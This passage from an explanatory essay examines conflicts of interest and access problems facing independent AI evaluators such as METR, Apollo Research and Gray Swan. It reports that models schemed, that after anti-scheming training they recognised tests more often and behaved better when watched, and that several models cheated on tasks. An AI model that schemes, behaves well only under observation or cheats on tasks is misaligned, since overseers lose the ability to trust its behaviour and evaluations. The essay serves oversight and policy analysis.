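An evaluator depends on the developer's staff as well as its management. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

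The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

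Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company may reasonably dismiss someone for passing on trade secrets, even to an evaluator it invited in. But the effect on other employees could be much the same whichever account is right. An engineer who had read about colleagues losing their jobs over contact with an evaluator would probably check with a lawyer before making a remark like the one in the pathogen case, and might decide to say nothing.

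A written protocol would reduce the damage. The developer and the evaluator could agree in advance on which employees may talk to evaluators and what they may disclose, and the developer could promise not to punish anyone who follows the protocol. That promise would protect employees better if a court could enforce it.

### Apollo Research and Gray Swan

Apollo Research, a British evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, takes the opposite view from METR on payment. Apollo says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market fee, because it wants evaluation to grow into a normal industry. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer stays out of that developer's evaluation.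 Apollo starts each project at its highest level of secrecy and has to justify sharing more. Its published rules do not specify whether a client can stop a report.

They also cover financial interests but not shared authorship, which matters because Apollo has helped OpenAI study a remedy for the behaviour Apollo tests for. In September 2025 the two published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. A model schemes when it pretends to go along with its developer's wishes while pursuing another aim. In the study, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models learned to recall and reason about rules against covert action before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

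The two organisations themselves reported that, after the training, the models more often recognised that they were being tested, and that this made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations the models don't recognise as tests.

Apollo has also tested OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5. If OpenAI uses similar training in a later model and Apollo finds little scheming, Apollo will be favourably judging a method it helped to develop, possibly using tests similar to those used in development. Its openness about the first results is some evidence that it would report bad news, but a different evaluator with new tests would be more convincing. Few organisations have Apollo's experience with scheming, so a strict ban on judging after advising could leave the job to a less able evaluator. Apollo could be somewhat biased and still be the better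 judge if a newcomer would miss many more problems.

Gray Swan, an American security company, charges developers and other businesses to test their AI systems and sells them software that filters attacks. In early December 2026 it also launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

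A company that both ranks developers and sells to them has some of the same conflicts of interest as a credit rating agency. A developer with a bad score might buy the company's services in the hope of a better one, and a client might learn what the tests measure. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model cheated least in the tests. That is a reason to have the tests repeated independently, but it isn't evidence that anyone adjusted the scores. The large gap between Google's two models suggests that the scores depend on more than which company made a model. To judge the ranking, readers would need to know which developers are clients and whether any of them had seen the scenarios beforehand.

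### Standards, pooled fees and cooling-off periods

Evaluators can gain some bargaining power with developers by agreeing on their terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If every evaluator insists on these conditions, a developer can't avoid them by choosing a less demanding evaluator, so each evaluator has less reason to fear losing work by being strict. But the standard is voluntary, and a developer can still refuse to take part or hire somebody outside the group. Many businesses, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients, and not all of them will want stricter terms.

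Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a more ambitious plan in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A new federal clearinghouse would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and act as a neutral go-between in assigning auditors. Auditors would no longer need to please a developer to win its next contract, a change similar to the one the researchers made in Gujarat.

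The scheme is optional, though, so a developer could leave it. If five developers contributed equally, one departure would cost the pool a fifth of its income, and the clearinghouse would know this when a developer complained about an auditor. Assigning auditors also makes little difference when there are few firms to choose from. If only three firms can test for scheming and one has advised the developer, two are left, and the developer can prepare for both.

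Politics would also remain a risk. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government supervision partly because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the federal government would create the clearinghouse, and whoever controlled accreditation could favour lenient firms or exclude unpopular ones. A White House that can stop CAISSI from publishing might also pressure a clearinghouse. Fixed terms for its board and a duty to publish the reasons for each decision would make it harder to interfere quietly.

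Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from jobs rather than fees. They stop evaluators from going easy on a company they hope to join next month, and stop a developer's former employees from judging recent colleagues. They can't do much about a marriage or an old friendship, and they keep scarce experts from judging developers. If ten experts a year moved from developers to evaluators and each had to wait two years before judging anyone, about 20 would be waiting at any time. If the rule barred recruits only from judging their old employer, they could still judge the other four frontier developers, though they might have reasons to be hard on a former rival.

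### Compulsory access

A legal right to see models would let an evaluator publish an unflattering report without risking its access to the next model. The other remedies leave evaluators dependent on developers for that access. A legal right would also let a government assign a separate evaluator as judge without asking the developer's permission. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the lack of such a right as a gap in Britain's arrangements, and the European Commission already has one.

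But a legal right of access applies only to those the law names. If the law names only a government body, politicians may still influence its findings, and private evaluators will still need developers' permission. The law could instead let accredited private auditors use the right on the government's behalf. Neither approach would supply the experts needed to separate the roles, or make nervous engineers more willing to talk to evaluators.

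The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't fine anyone or write safety rules. It can't employ a specialist in every engine and aircraft, so it lets manufacturers and airlines lend engineers to help establish the facts. Those engineers don't take part when the board analyses the evidence and decides the probable cause. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

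Researchers at the think tank RAND warned that manufacturers facing large lawsuits may try to steer an investigation while helping with it. An investigator of AI incidents would depend even more on such help, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and there is no wreckage to inspect. The investigator would need its own copies of the logs and the exact version of the model involved. The law would have to require the developer to preserve both from the moment it learned of the incident.
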